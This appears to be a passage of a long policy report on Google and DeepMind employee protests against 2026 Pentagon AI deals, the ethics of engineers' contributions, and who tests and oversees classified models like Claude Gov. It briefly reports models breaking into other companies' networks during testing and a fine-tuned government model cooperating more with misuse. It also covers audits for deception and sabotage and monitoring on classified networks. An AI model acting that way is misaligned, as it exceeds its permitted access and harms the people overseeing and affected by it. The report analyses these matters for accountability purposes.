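Google gradually returned to military work. It won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, The Next Web notes, and in February 2025 it removed the weapons pledge from its principles. Nearly 200 staff at Google DeepMind, which builds the company's Gemini models, had already signed a letter in May 2024 asking Google to drop its military contracts, as Time magazine reported that August. The pledge's removal then led some of DeepMind's UK staff to start organising a union, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED.

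In late February 2026, while Anthropic was resisting the Pentagon's demands, Turner and a few friends wrote a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. About 250 people signed within a day or two. Dean had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner hoped Dean would stop Google from accepting the terms Anthropic had refused.

In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. According to the D.C. Circuit's docket, they signed in their personal capacities. By Turner's account, although they worked for competitors, they told the court that Anthropic's technical and policy concerns were legitimate. Eighteen DeepMind employees signed, as did Dean.

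Some Pentagon officials already feared that Google might back out of a contract as it had in 2018. The brief made them more wary, according to New York Times reporting that Turner quotes. Their wariness is the clearest sign that staff affected the 2026 deals, but it may not have helped the staff's cause, because a supplier that has to win back a customer's trust has a reason to accept looser terms.

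On April 27 more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026) reports that most of the signatories worked on AI. According to Turner, news that Google had signed a classified deal came out the same day. A week later the letter had about a thousand signatures, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). Google's leaders told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the US military.

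The union campaign has lasted longer. In May, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted to seek recognition. They wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body and give staff a right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Google rejected voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service, as Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports. On November 12, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the UK body that settles recognition disputes, to clear the way for a ballot. DeepMind says it has acted in good faith throughout.

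### Resignations

At least one senior employee left OpenAI over its February deal, according to Nolan. Four people have publicly linked their departure from Google to its military work. Turner, who became unable to work after the deal, published his reasons in July. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, said management had lost its moral compass (Collins, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026). Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who left in early October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses and little knowledge of them (王, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, 2026).

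Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London, resigned later that month. Her case is unusual because her work was so far from the military. She had been using AI to route electricity through power grids more efficiently, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she came to think of that work as "building the nice face of the devil".

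Dean had left Google by August. Turner thinks this honoured the 2018 pledge, but says no public information connects the departure to the Pentagon deal.

Other people may have left for the same reasons without saying so. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind's employment contract forbade researchers to disparage the company for the rest of their lives. Liguori spoke out anyway, and the company is now looking to amend the clause. Her resignation seems to have changed what former staff may say, but it hasn't affected any military contract.

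### How many employees the signatures represent

The percentages below assume that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and has about 190,000 now. The layoff figure comes from TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026).

| Action | Supporters | Share of the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Maven petition, 2018 | About 4,000 | Nearly 5% of Alphabet |
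| DeepMind letter, May 2024 | Nearly 200 | About 5% of DeepMind |
| Letter against classified work, by early May 2026 | About 1,000 | About 0.5% of Alphabet |
| Petition for layoff protections, by July 2026 | Over 4,500 | About 2.4% of Alphabet |
| Vote to seek union recognition, May 2026 | 98% of union members voting at DeepMind | Unknown |

The military letter drew a far smaller share of Google's workforce than the Maven petition had. Fear of retaliation and tighter control of internal discussion may explain some of the difference, but the layoff petition shows that thousands of Google employees were still willing to sign a petition in 2026. However, the military letter had been public for only a week, and some staff had never heard of it because Google hadn't announced the deal internally. Its signatories were also concentrated among people who work on AI, so the share of Gemini staff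 who signed must be well above 0.5%.

The 98% figure covers only people who had already joined a union that was campaigning on the issue. Fortune reported at the time that DeepMind's wider staff had not voted.

We can't tell from their silence whether the other employees approve of military work, dislike it mildly or are afraid to sign. A survey of a random sample of staff would settle this, but no frontier company appears to have published one on the 2026 deals. The best older evidence is a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues of researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were much less opposed to work on military logistics. If frontier staff think similarly, many who would refuse to build a weapon would not mind helping the army schedule its lorries, but the same base model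 can be used for both.

### What changed between 2018 and 2026

Staff have less bargaining power than they had in 2018. An engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened employees, and that Google had closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that people used to organise. Google could also point out in 2026 that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms.

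The technology has also changed the moral problem. In 2018 an engineer working on Gmail's spam filter had very little to do with Maven, and one whose manager asked for help with drone footage could try to move to another team. An engineer today might fix a bug that makes Gemini lose track of names in long documents. The fix helps a student reading a Russian novel, a hospital working with patient records and an intelligence analyst reading intercepted messages, and the engineer can't withhold it from the analyst alone.

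The Maven protesters also knew what they were protesting, and could ask what the software found in the footage and what the Pentagon did with the results. A Gemini engineer without a clearance can't find out whether analysts use the model for translation or for choosing targets. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that "the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways".

Google can still turn down work whose purpose is obvious. Turner reports that the company stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. But once a company has agreed to allow any lawful use, the military doesn't have to describe each new use, so a reviewer may never see the ones worth refusing.

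### When a contributor is responsible

Suppose an officer relies on a model's summary that names the wrong house, and a missile kills the family inside. Hundreds of people helped make the model. Each person's degree of responsibility depends on what they intended, what they could foresee, how close their work was to the strike, and whether refusing would have changed anything.

Intention matters, but it doesn't excuse everything. Somebody who improves a model for students doesn't intend anyone's death, and many ethical traditions allow an act with a harmful side effect if the harm is unintended and the good is large enough to justify it. But we still blame a driver who speeds past a school for taking the risk, even though the driver doesn't intend to hit a child.

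Foreknowledge also matters. Since the spring of 2026, anyone at Google who follows the news has known that the military may use Gemini on secret networks, but not how. Turner argues that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". This is a strong argument against executives who agreed not to know, but a weaker one against a junior engineer who never heard about the contract. Her ignorance gets harder to defend once a colleague has shown her the letter.

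A person's closeness to a harm depends partly on how many other people must make a free choice before it occurs. Before an improvement to a base model can contribute to a missile strike, a company has to sell the model, somebody has to adapt it, and an officer has to trust its answer and order the strike. Any of them could refuse, which usually reduces the responsibility of the person who improved the model. Her contribution may still be large, because improving the base model may affect more military tasks than any single piece of military fine-tuning.

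The case for refusing often seems to fail when someone else would do the work anyway. In a famous 1973 example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, George, a chemist who badly needs work, could take a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. If only results matter, George should take the job. Williams thought this reasoning left out George's integrity, because it treats his deepest commitments as one more item to add up.

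An AI engineer's position is similar. If her work would bring the next model forward by two weeks, and the company could replace her with someone nearly as good, her refusal might delay the model by a few days. The Pentagon could use another supplier's model in the meantime. It replaced Claude for most classified work within months, so even a whole company's refusal had a limited effect on what soldiers could do.

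But "someone else would do it" can't be a complete excuse, since it would also excuse a clerk in a secret police force. The prediction can also be wrong. If 300 engineers each stay because they think they make no difference, the company keeps all 300, but it would struggle if they all left. A few people may matter a great deal on their own. Turner guessed that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that ten people who were hard to replace, or perhaps Dean alone, could have stopped the deal. As far as the public record shows, nobody tested this.

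### Three employees

A pretraining engineer makes the base model cheaper to train. She has no military aim and knows only in general that the military will use the result, and several decisions separate her work from any strike. Nearly all the people she helps are probably civilians. If she thinks the military's uses are mostly legitimate, she can reasonably stay. She still has good reason to sign a letter or press her managers for better contract terms, because she would give up far less by doing so than by resigning.

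But if she thinks the military's uses are gravely wrong, declining military projects won't end her contribution to them, because she has never worked on one. She would have to stop working on the base model. I don't think she is obliged to, because her contribution is remote and replaceable, but she wouldn't be confused or self-indulgent if she did.

*A fine-tuning engineer with a security clearance* trains the government model on military tasks to make it useful to the military. If she teaches it to rank targets, a strike on a highly ranked target is one of the results she was working towards. She is also harder to replace at short notice, because a successor may have to wait for a clearance. She therefore bears more responsibility than the pretraining engineer and has a weaker excuse for continuing while in doubt.

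An engineer who works on a model's military uses may have less reason for doubt than the people who sign letters, because she might see how officers check the model's answers and they can't. If she believes in her country's defence and has seen good safeguards, she could work with a clearer conscience than a colleague who improves the base model and prefers not to think about its military uses.

Suppose a safety researcher makes the military model more reliable, so that it invents a location in 1 of every 1,000 reports instead of 4. If the military processes 2,000 reports, the number of invented locations falls from 8 to 2. But commanders may trust the better model with 10,000 reports, and it would then invent 10 locations, more than before. Whether this is worse depends on what would otherwise have happened to the extra 8,000 reports. If tired analysts would have made 30 mistakes in them,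 she has prevented harm. If nobody would have acted on them, she may have helped to cause some.

Her decision should therefore depend on what kind of reliability she is improving, and on whether the military limits the model to tasks it has passed tests for. Some of this work is easy to defend. Developers look for signs of deception in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Turner, who left over the deal, warns that classified networks won't by default have anyone trained to do this, and hopes the military will develop the expertise. A researcher who taught military staff to do it would reduce a danger to everyone, including civilians in the war zone, and would add little to the model's usefulness as a weapon.

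### The case against objecting

The Pentagon's argument that elected governments should make military decisions applies to staff as well as suppliers, since Google's engineers aren't elected either. The Miami Herald's *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the department accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power", and it could say the same of staff who try to make a company refuse. OpenAI adds a moral reason to take part, saying it wants the people who defend the United States to have the best tools. Anyone who relies on soldiers for protection should take that reason seriously.

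A person who resigns doesn't veto anything, though, because the government can still buy the model. Democracies also generally let civilians decline to make weapons. Staff who press for contract limits are joining a negotiation the Pentagon accepts. Emil Michael told CNBC that guardrails are "negotiable", within the government's values and restrictions. The objection becomes stronger as the protest grows. If engineers at every frontier company agreed to withhold their models, a few thousand unelected people really would be limiting national defence. They should want Congress to write the rules and be ready to accept rules they would not have chosen.

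Staff also lack the facts, and may imagine autonomous weapons when soldiers are using the model to fill in travel forms. An employee told Computer Weekly that DeepMind's leaders have repeatedly told staff, apparently in reference to Israel, that their work has only administrative uses. The employee replied that administrative help still makes a military campaign cheaper and faster. That is right, but it applies equally to a campaign the employee would support, so the real disagreement is about the war. People who don't know what the classified uses are have little reason to be confident about them, whether or not they object. The company asks its staff to trust that these uses are acceptable, and Kirsch complains that the company itself has little means of knowing.

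Safety researchers worry most about losing influence. If the people who care about misuse leave, those who remain will care less. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has argued for keeping a say in decisions instead of relying on formal governance structures. Turner answers that Hassabis had a say and Google still signed a contract with no binding limits on autonomous weapons or surveillance. Staying can also make a pledge worthless, because managers learn that the people who signed it won't act on it.

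Turner's story supports both staying and leaving. Because he worked at DeepMind, he could gather eight of the DeepMind signatures on the brief and reach Dean and Hassabis directly. The cancelled drone bid also suggests that insiders sometimes win. But senior policy staff did not answer his proposal, and Liguori got the company to reconsider its gagging clause by leaving and speaking out. Staying makes sense for someone who can name a decision they expect to influence and a point at which they would leave, because without those, "keeping influence" can justify staying through anything.

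### What the proposed remedies could achieve

Opt-outs by project would help the engineer with a security clearance and hardly anyone else. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's union organisers want staff to have the right to refuse work for ethical reasons, especially on technology that lets militaries automate killing. Suppose 100 people work on Gemini's base training and 20 of them use this right. Those 20 will never write military training examples, but the Pentagon will still get the same base model.

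A company could offer a wider opt-out by moving those 20 people to models that it doesn't supply to the military, such as a specialised model that predicts protein shapes. That would separate their work from military use fairly well, and a large laboratory could afford it. It might not satisfy everyone, since Liguori already had a civilian project and left because she was ashamed of her employer.

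*Notice of new uses* is hard to give when the uses are secret or the company doesn't know about them. Google may not know what analysts asked Gemini last week, but it could tell its engineers when it is negotiating a classified contract, what limits the contract contains, and whether the government has asked it to weaken any filters. None of that would reveal an operation. Staff would need to hear before the company signs, because afterwards they can only accept the deal or leave. This is the easiest remedy to adopt, and Google's failure to announce its April deal internally is hard to defend.

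*Ethics review* can work at the right level because it applies to the company's decision to supply the model rather than to one employee's tasks. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for a seven-member review body at Google, and experts in military and surveillance law suggested improvements. The chief scientist would appoint the members, and Google's cloud division, which sells to the government, would get two seats. The body would advise the chief scientist and chief executive in private, and could delay a contract by at most ten days. If they overruled it, all the AI staff would be told in a yearly report.

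This design gives executives a reason to listen without giving staff a veto. Its weakness is that it depends on one person. Turner meant that person to be Dean, who left within five months of their meeting about it. The body would also have little to review once Google had agreed to any lawful use, so it would have to insist on narrower terms at the start, and the Pentagon might then buy from another company. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, but thinks Google could have turned down the deal and perhaps taken a joint position with Anthropic and OpenAI.

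Collective bargaining would make it harder for managers to ignore staff, but UK law wouldn't require DeepMind to bargain over military contracts. A union that wins recognition through the Central Arbitration Committee gets the right to bargain over "pay, hours and holidays", according to the UK government's *Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1*. DeepMind makes the same point about its own staff. The company could still agree to discuss military contracts. The ballot would also cover only 1,000 to 1,200 people in London, while DeepMind has about a dozen other offices in North America and Europe.

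The union's supporters have another idea, a "research strike", that better suits a shared base model. Staff would stop doing work that they expect to improve Gemini significantly, but carry on with the rest of their jobs. This would hold back improvements to every version, including those used by students and hospitals, and it wouldn't affect models the Pentagon already has. Liguori told Steinhorn that companies can't withstand strikes because their systems need continuous maintenance. That is true of a public chatbot, but a copy on an air-gapped network can keep running on the same weights for as long as the military wants.

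## Who is accountable for the safety of a classified model

Some researchers stay at a company with military contracts because they trust its published safety promises. Most of those promises concern publicly available models. Whether they also cover a classified version depends on how the company defines a "deployed" model and on laws that mostly do not apply to military use.

### Anthropic's published results for Claude Gov

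In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that its main Claude Gov model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, "lightly fine-tuned" to refuse less in classified settings. Anthropic started from the finished public model, which already had its refusals and values, and trained some of the refusals away. The 2025 announcement had left this open.

Anthropic tested Claude Gov with an automated audit, in which another AI model placed it in simulated situations to see how it behaved. Claude Gov cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse. In some cases this went beyond the behaviour Anthropic had meant to change, a side effect consistent with experiments on narrow fine-tuning. Its scores for deception and sabotage hardly changed.

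Anthropic concluded that Claude Gov's extra cooperation with improper requests had little to do with sabotage, the danger covered in that part of the report. That is fair, but anyone worried about mass surveillance will care more about the misuse result. Anthropic published no rates or examples for it, so an outsider can't tell whether Claude Gov went from accepting 2 improper requests in 100 to accepting 4 or 40. Anthropic also redacted some details to protect its intellectual property.

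Anthropic said in 2025 that its Claude Gov models went through the same safety testing as its other models, but the published tests of this later version were much lighter. Anthropic relied on the public model's earlier results for most questions and tested only behaviour, with a simpler setup than it used for its newest model. It may have done more in private. Lighter testing makes sense for capabilities, which a light fine-tune rarely changes much, but less sense for behaviour, which Anthropic warns in the same report can change significantly with small amounts of fine-tuning.

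The report's assumptions about governments have held up poorly. Anthropic considered whether a model might slant the information that reaches senior officials, and took some comfort in governments' tendency to adopt new technology cautiously. But a month earlier, Hegseth had already set his 30-day deadline for installing new models.

Anthropic also listed events that would call its conclusions into doubt, including credible evidence that a major government was relying on a language model in a way that let the model heavily influence high-stakes decisions. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", as The Intercept notes. Anthropic could reply that officers made the decisions and Claude only helped them, but it had no way to check this because it couldn't see the prompts.

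### Company frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a company's published plan for handling severe risks. The July version of Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months on "all publicly deployed models" and on internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. This commitment may not cover Claude Gov, which isn't publicly deployed and, when it runs on the Pentagon's machines, is arguably not internal to Anthropic.

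Under the policy, Anthropic can voluntarily include other models without expanding its commitments. The July wording would therefore allow Anthropic to leave Claude Gov out of its next report without breaking a promise. This may be a drafting mistake, because Anthropic had described the February version as requiring reports on "all our deployed models". Anthropic could close the gap by adding a few words.

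Outside reviewers wouldn't fill the gap either. The policy requires an outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model powerful enough to automate AI research. Those reviewers see nearly everything, but Anthropic can withhold what the law forbids it to share, which would include classified results. A more useful provision requires the executive in charge of the policy to check that major contracts are consistent with it, so that executive could object before the company signs a military deal.

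A system card is the safety document a company publishes with a new model. Anthropic (2026) issued a single card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of the same model, so one card can cover more than one version. Anthropic later corrected mistakes in the card, including a summary that gave the alignment risk as "low" when the main text gave it as "very low". Any reader could have spotted that mismatch, but a classified card would have far fewer readers to catch its mistakes.

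The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers models that the company plans to deploy externally. It also calls for reassessment when a change in how people use a model makes earlier safety findings unreliable. A classified ChatGPT with fewer refusals would plausibly qualify for reassessment, but the framework doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing a system card for every version. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is organised around dangerous capabilities and has no separate category for military customers. Neither company appears to have published a system or model card for ChatGPT Mil or Gemini for Government.

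All of these frameworks cover both the harm a model could do and the safeguards against that misuse. If Google finds that Gemini can't help much with nerve agents, the finding should hold for a lightly tuned military version, which has nearly the same knowledge. But a finding that Gemini's filters block 99% of such requests wouldn't apply to a version with different filters. Government customers ask to change refusals and filters, so a public card is least reliable about safeguards, which matter most for a military model.

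### What the laws cover

Company frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anything a framework leaves out can therefore also be missing from what a government enforces.

The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that organisations supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a European army lends its system to a flood-relief agency, that use comes under the Act because it falls outside those purposes.

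The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems people build with them. A company that sells one of the most capable models in Europe must test it for severe risks, reduce those risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Act's military exclusion covers systems, so it doesn't release Anthropic or OpenAI from their duties for the models they sell to Europeans, even though the Pentagon has used versions of the same models.

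Under guidance the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model's life begins with its main training run and includes any later fine-tuning by its developer. Claude Gov would therefore be one stage in the life of a regulated model. But the Pentagon's copy wasn't sold in Europe, and EU law leaves national security to governments, so the Commission almost certainly couldn't require access to test it. If the Commission found a fault in the shared base model, it could make the company fix it for European customers, but it couldn't get the repaired version onto a US military network.

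California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

A government model can easily meet that definition, but other parts of the law limit what California can require. Lawful federal activity doesn't count as a catastrophic risk, developers may redact material to protect national security, and the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Anthropic could also argue that light fine-tuning is not a substantial modification, so Claude Gov wouldn't need its own report. California can therefore demand little information about the military model, though it can demand a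 good deal about the public one.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). The order also called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework.

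Early access of this kind could help the Pentagon, because a fault that government testers find in the public model is probably in the military version too. But if a company gives the government a model on June 1, releases it on July 1 and delivers a fine-tuned military version on July 31, the testers will have finished before the military version exists. Somebody would have to test the military version in July for the extra cooperation with misuse that Anthropic found in Claude Gov.

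### Who tests the military version

According to Judge Lin, the Pentagon and the cloud providers do that testing. How well they do it depends on staff and money, and one of the Pentagon's main test offices has lost much of both.

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees testing of the military's major weapons systems. It oversees 268 systems, some of which use a lot of AI. Hegseth cut the office's staff by half and ended all its contractor support, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for civil liberties.

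These cuts are only indirect evidence about Claude Gov. A language model that summarises reports is not a major weapons system, and the office may never have tested such a model. But its specialists know how to test whether equipment works under battlefield conditions, and chatbots need the same kind of testing. Toh and Ayoub cite a Bloomberg report that Maven's image recognition identified a tank about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30% of the time in snow, while soldiers managed 84%. A developer that tested only in good weather would have missed the drop in accuracy.

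The Pentagon was short of AI testers before the cuts. In 2021 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys technology from start-ups, asked suppliers to fill in worksheets about the safety of their AI. A review the next year found that many had left out basic details of how their algorithms worked. It also found that the department lacked "appropriate personnel or tools" to check compliance and depended on suppliers to monitor themselves.

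Suppliers are also helping to write the tests. Scale AI, which sells language-model products to the Pentagon, has developed a framework for testing military uses of such models. Some industry leaders want "more mature vendors" to certify their own software. Toh and Ayoub compare this to the US aviation regulator's decision to let Boeing oversee much of its own safety, which experts believe contributed to the design flaws behind two fatal crashes. There is no public evidence that a badly tested language model has caused a comparable disaster, so the comparison is a warning about what can happen.

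Government institutes could do some of the work more independently, because they have no weapons programme to defend and don't sell models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2024, under its former name, it set up a task force with the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the Energy Department to study models' national security risks. However, such an institute would need access to the fine-tuned government version and to realistic classified tasks, which only the Pentagon can provide.

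### Should developers forecast their own risks?

The July 2025 contracts made the companies responsible for part of the risk assessment. All four include "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which a company predicts what dangers its next models might pose. The Pentagon's reasoning, as quoted by The Intercept, is that the companies have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and know what is coming, so they can help the department "avoid strategic surprise".

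Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that this is a conflict of interest. She told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts have offered little evidence and tend to emphasise risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. Warning that the next model will be frighteningly powerful also helps to promote it. She thinks letting companies judge risks with "life-or-death consequences" undermines democracy, and wants independent assessors instead. She also doubts that the companies are competent to help build guardrails, since OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing.

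The best reply is that nobody knows as much about the models as their developer, which has the weights, the training records and months of experience with unreleased versions. Anthropic itself produced the clearest public evidence of a side effect in a government model, which no outsider could have done without a copy of Claude Gov.

Developers also miss problems on systems they control and can fully inspect. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons didn't run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month lapse in a later Risk Report.

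Khlaaf is right that a company shouldn't judge its own product, but the Pentagon should keep asking developers what they expect and could have someone else check their forecasts. For example, if a company predicts that its next model will invent fewer locations, a tester could record the predicted rate, measure the actual rate after delivery, and publish how often each supplier's forecasts are correct. Over a few years, the department would learn which companies' forecasts to trust.

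Emil Michael has also said that developers are responsible for what their models can do. Speaking in June about models that could serve as cyber weapons, such as Anthropic's Mythos, he said companies must be "careful and thoughtful", Stassis reports. This is consistent with his view that suppliers shouldn't restrict lawful military uses, because a company can be responsible for a product's dangers without controlling how soldiers use it, though only for the dangers it hears about.

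### The nuclear classifier

A project by Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons, has shown that safety knowledge can pass between secret and civilian work. Anthropic described the project in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025).

The agency knew which questions suggest that someone is trying to build a bomb, but much of that knowledge is secret. Anthropic couldn't share its millions of conversations because it had promised its users privacy. So the agency wrote a list of warning signs that it could safely release, and Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. They tested the classifier on artificial conversations, and Anthropic then began using it on some of Claude's real traffic.

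Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in these early tests. The classifier caught 94.8% of the conversations about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms.

That is a good result, but it doesn't mean that false alarms will be rare in practice. If the test contained 100 harmless conversations, a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would still have had about a one in three chance of finishing without a false alarm. If the public had a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects in a month, and 100 dangerous ones, that classifier would flag 10,000 harmless conversations along with about 95 dangerous ones, and someone would need a second way to sort them.

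The project succeeded because the agency could express what it knew as general warning signs. The same classifier would be useless on a network for nuclear weapons scientists, whose ordinary work would constantly trigger it. A government version would need different thresholds, and probably different staff to read the alerts.

### Two defects

The nuclear project required a planned, friendly partnership, but people find most faults by accident. What happens next depends largely on which side of the classification boundary the fault is found. Two hypothetical faults illustrate this, both in a model that a company sells to the public and, in a lightly fine-tuned version, to the Pentagon.

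A law firm notices that when the public model summarises scanned files of more than 200 pages, it sometimes skips a block in the middle and writes as if it had read everything. The Pentagon installed its copy of the model four months ago. An intelligence analyst notices that when the military version reads transcripts of phone calls, it confuses speakers who share a family name, and so attributes one man's threat to his cousin.

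| | Skipped pages (public model) | Confused speakers (classified use) |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it | The law firm, then the company, which can warn the Pentagon | The analyst, her supervisor and perhaps a contractor |
| Who may hear the details | Anyone | Cleared people who need to know |
| Who can fix the model | The company, but the Pentagon must test and install the new version | The company, once it has an example it is allowed to use |
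| Temporary measure | Split long files into short ones | Give each speaker a number |
| What the public can learn | The fault and the repair, but not whether it misled any analyst | The general fault, if the company can reproduce it with ordinary text |

In the case of the skipped pages, the company can warn the Pentagon without legal difficulty, and can even test its own copy of the military version first. But the installed weights don't change, so every long file that analysts summarise will carry the same risk until a new model arrives or somebody starts splitting the files. If the platform has processed 3,000 long files since installation, the company can't find out how many of the summaries were wrong, because only the Pentagon or its contractors can search the logs and rerun the files.

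The company also has to decide when to tell everyone else. An enemy who reads about the fault could hide an important sentence in the middle of a long document and leave it where the Pentagon will find it. Security researchers who find a software flaw often give the maker 90 days to fix it before they publish, but training, testing and approving a new military model could take longer. Meanwhile, hospitals are using the public version to read long medical records. Splitting files takes hardly any time to set up, so the company should warn the Pentagon first and tell the public within days.

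A summary that confuses the speakers is much harder to deal with. The monitor on a classified network looks for misuse, and a mistake in a summary wouldn't raise its risk score. Even if the analyst reports the error, most of the company's training staff can't see the transcript, because it is secret and they lack clearances. Somebody therefore has to write a fictional conversation that produces the same mistake, and an official has to approve its release. This may take several attempts, because the fault might depend on the dialect or on how the agency formats its transcripts. Cleared researchers, whom OpenAI says it keeps involved, could help a lot, since they can see the original and know what the training team needs.

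The fault is probably also in the public model, where it could mislead a court interpreter or a journalist going through leaked recordings. Once the company has a fictional example of the fault, it can test and repair the public model and announce the problem, though it may not be allowed to say what led it to check.

If an officer acted on the wrong cousin's name, the public would almost certainly not learn whether anybody was hurt. According to Toh and Ayoub, the Pentagon's procedure for investigating civilian harm doesn't address decisions that AI helped to make. The developer may not know either. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

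Something similar happened with SKYNET, an older US intelligence program that searched phone records from Pakistan for terrorism suspects. It identified a journalist as a member of al-Qaeda because he often travelled to areas where militants were active, though he went there to report on them. The government put him on a watch list, as Toh and Ayoub recount. The public knows about this because Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked secret documents, for which the government charged him with espionage.

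### Whistleblowers with clearances

Suppose the analyst's supervisor ignores the mix-up of speakers, and a cleared engineer from the company wants to pursue it. She can't lawfully give the details to a reporter, an uncleared colleague or even her own lawyer, unless the lawyer is also cleared.

She does have some lawful ways to report a problem. Federal law protects employees of Pentagon contractors from reprisals for reporting certain serious problems to an inspector general, a member of Congress, the officials who oversee the contract or a responsible manager at their own company. These include breaches of the law, gross mismanagement, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A model that confuses two names in every hundred may not qualify until somebody has acted on one of the mistakes.

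Different rules apply to contractors who work for intelligence agencies. They can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. The process is fairly quick, and everyone who handles the complaint can hold the right clearance.

The engineer is also vulnerable because she needs a clearance to do her job. If the government suspends it, her employer may have no other work for her. The law forbids officials to suspend a clearance as a reprisal, but courts have long been reluctant to question decisions about clearances. California's SB 53 gives her little extra help. It protects employees who manage the most serious risks when they report a catastrophic danger, but it can't authorise anyone to reveal federal secrets.

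Companies can improve their own channels for raising safety concerns. Anthropic promises staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its safety policy, a choice of recipients and protection from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising them. DeepMind has a clause that does this, which it is now looking to amend. In March 2026 Anthropic posted an update that lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation.

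These channels have two defects when the model is classified. They handle breaches of the policy, but the policy does not promise a Risk Report on government models, so a serious fault in Claude Gov might not count as a breach. The executive who receives a complaint may also lack the clearance to read it. A company could fix the second problem by ensuring that at least one director and one senior safety employee, neither responsible for military sales, hold clearances high enough to hear any complaint.

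### Auditors, inspectors general and Congress

Anthropic's rules for its outside reviewers would be a good starting point for independent audits of classified models. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its survival shouldn't depend on pleasing AI companies. An auditor of a military model would also need to be independent of the Pentagon, which is difficult because a private firm needs a sponsor for its clearance, and the Pentagon could favour auditors it expects to be lenient.

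The Pentagon's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, don't depend on a sponsor. The inspector general has caught this kind of failure before. In 2022 it found that officials running an augmented-reality headset programme worth up to $22 billion had never defined how they would test whether soldiers found the headsets acceptable, according to Toh and Ayoub. A congressman later revealed that most soldiers who tried them had reported at least one physical impairment.

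An inspector general has only limited independence. The defense secretary can stop an audit that touches on sensitive operations or intelligence, although Congress must be told. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others.

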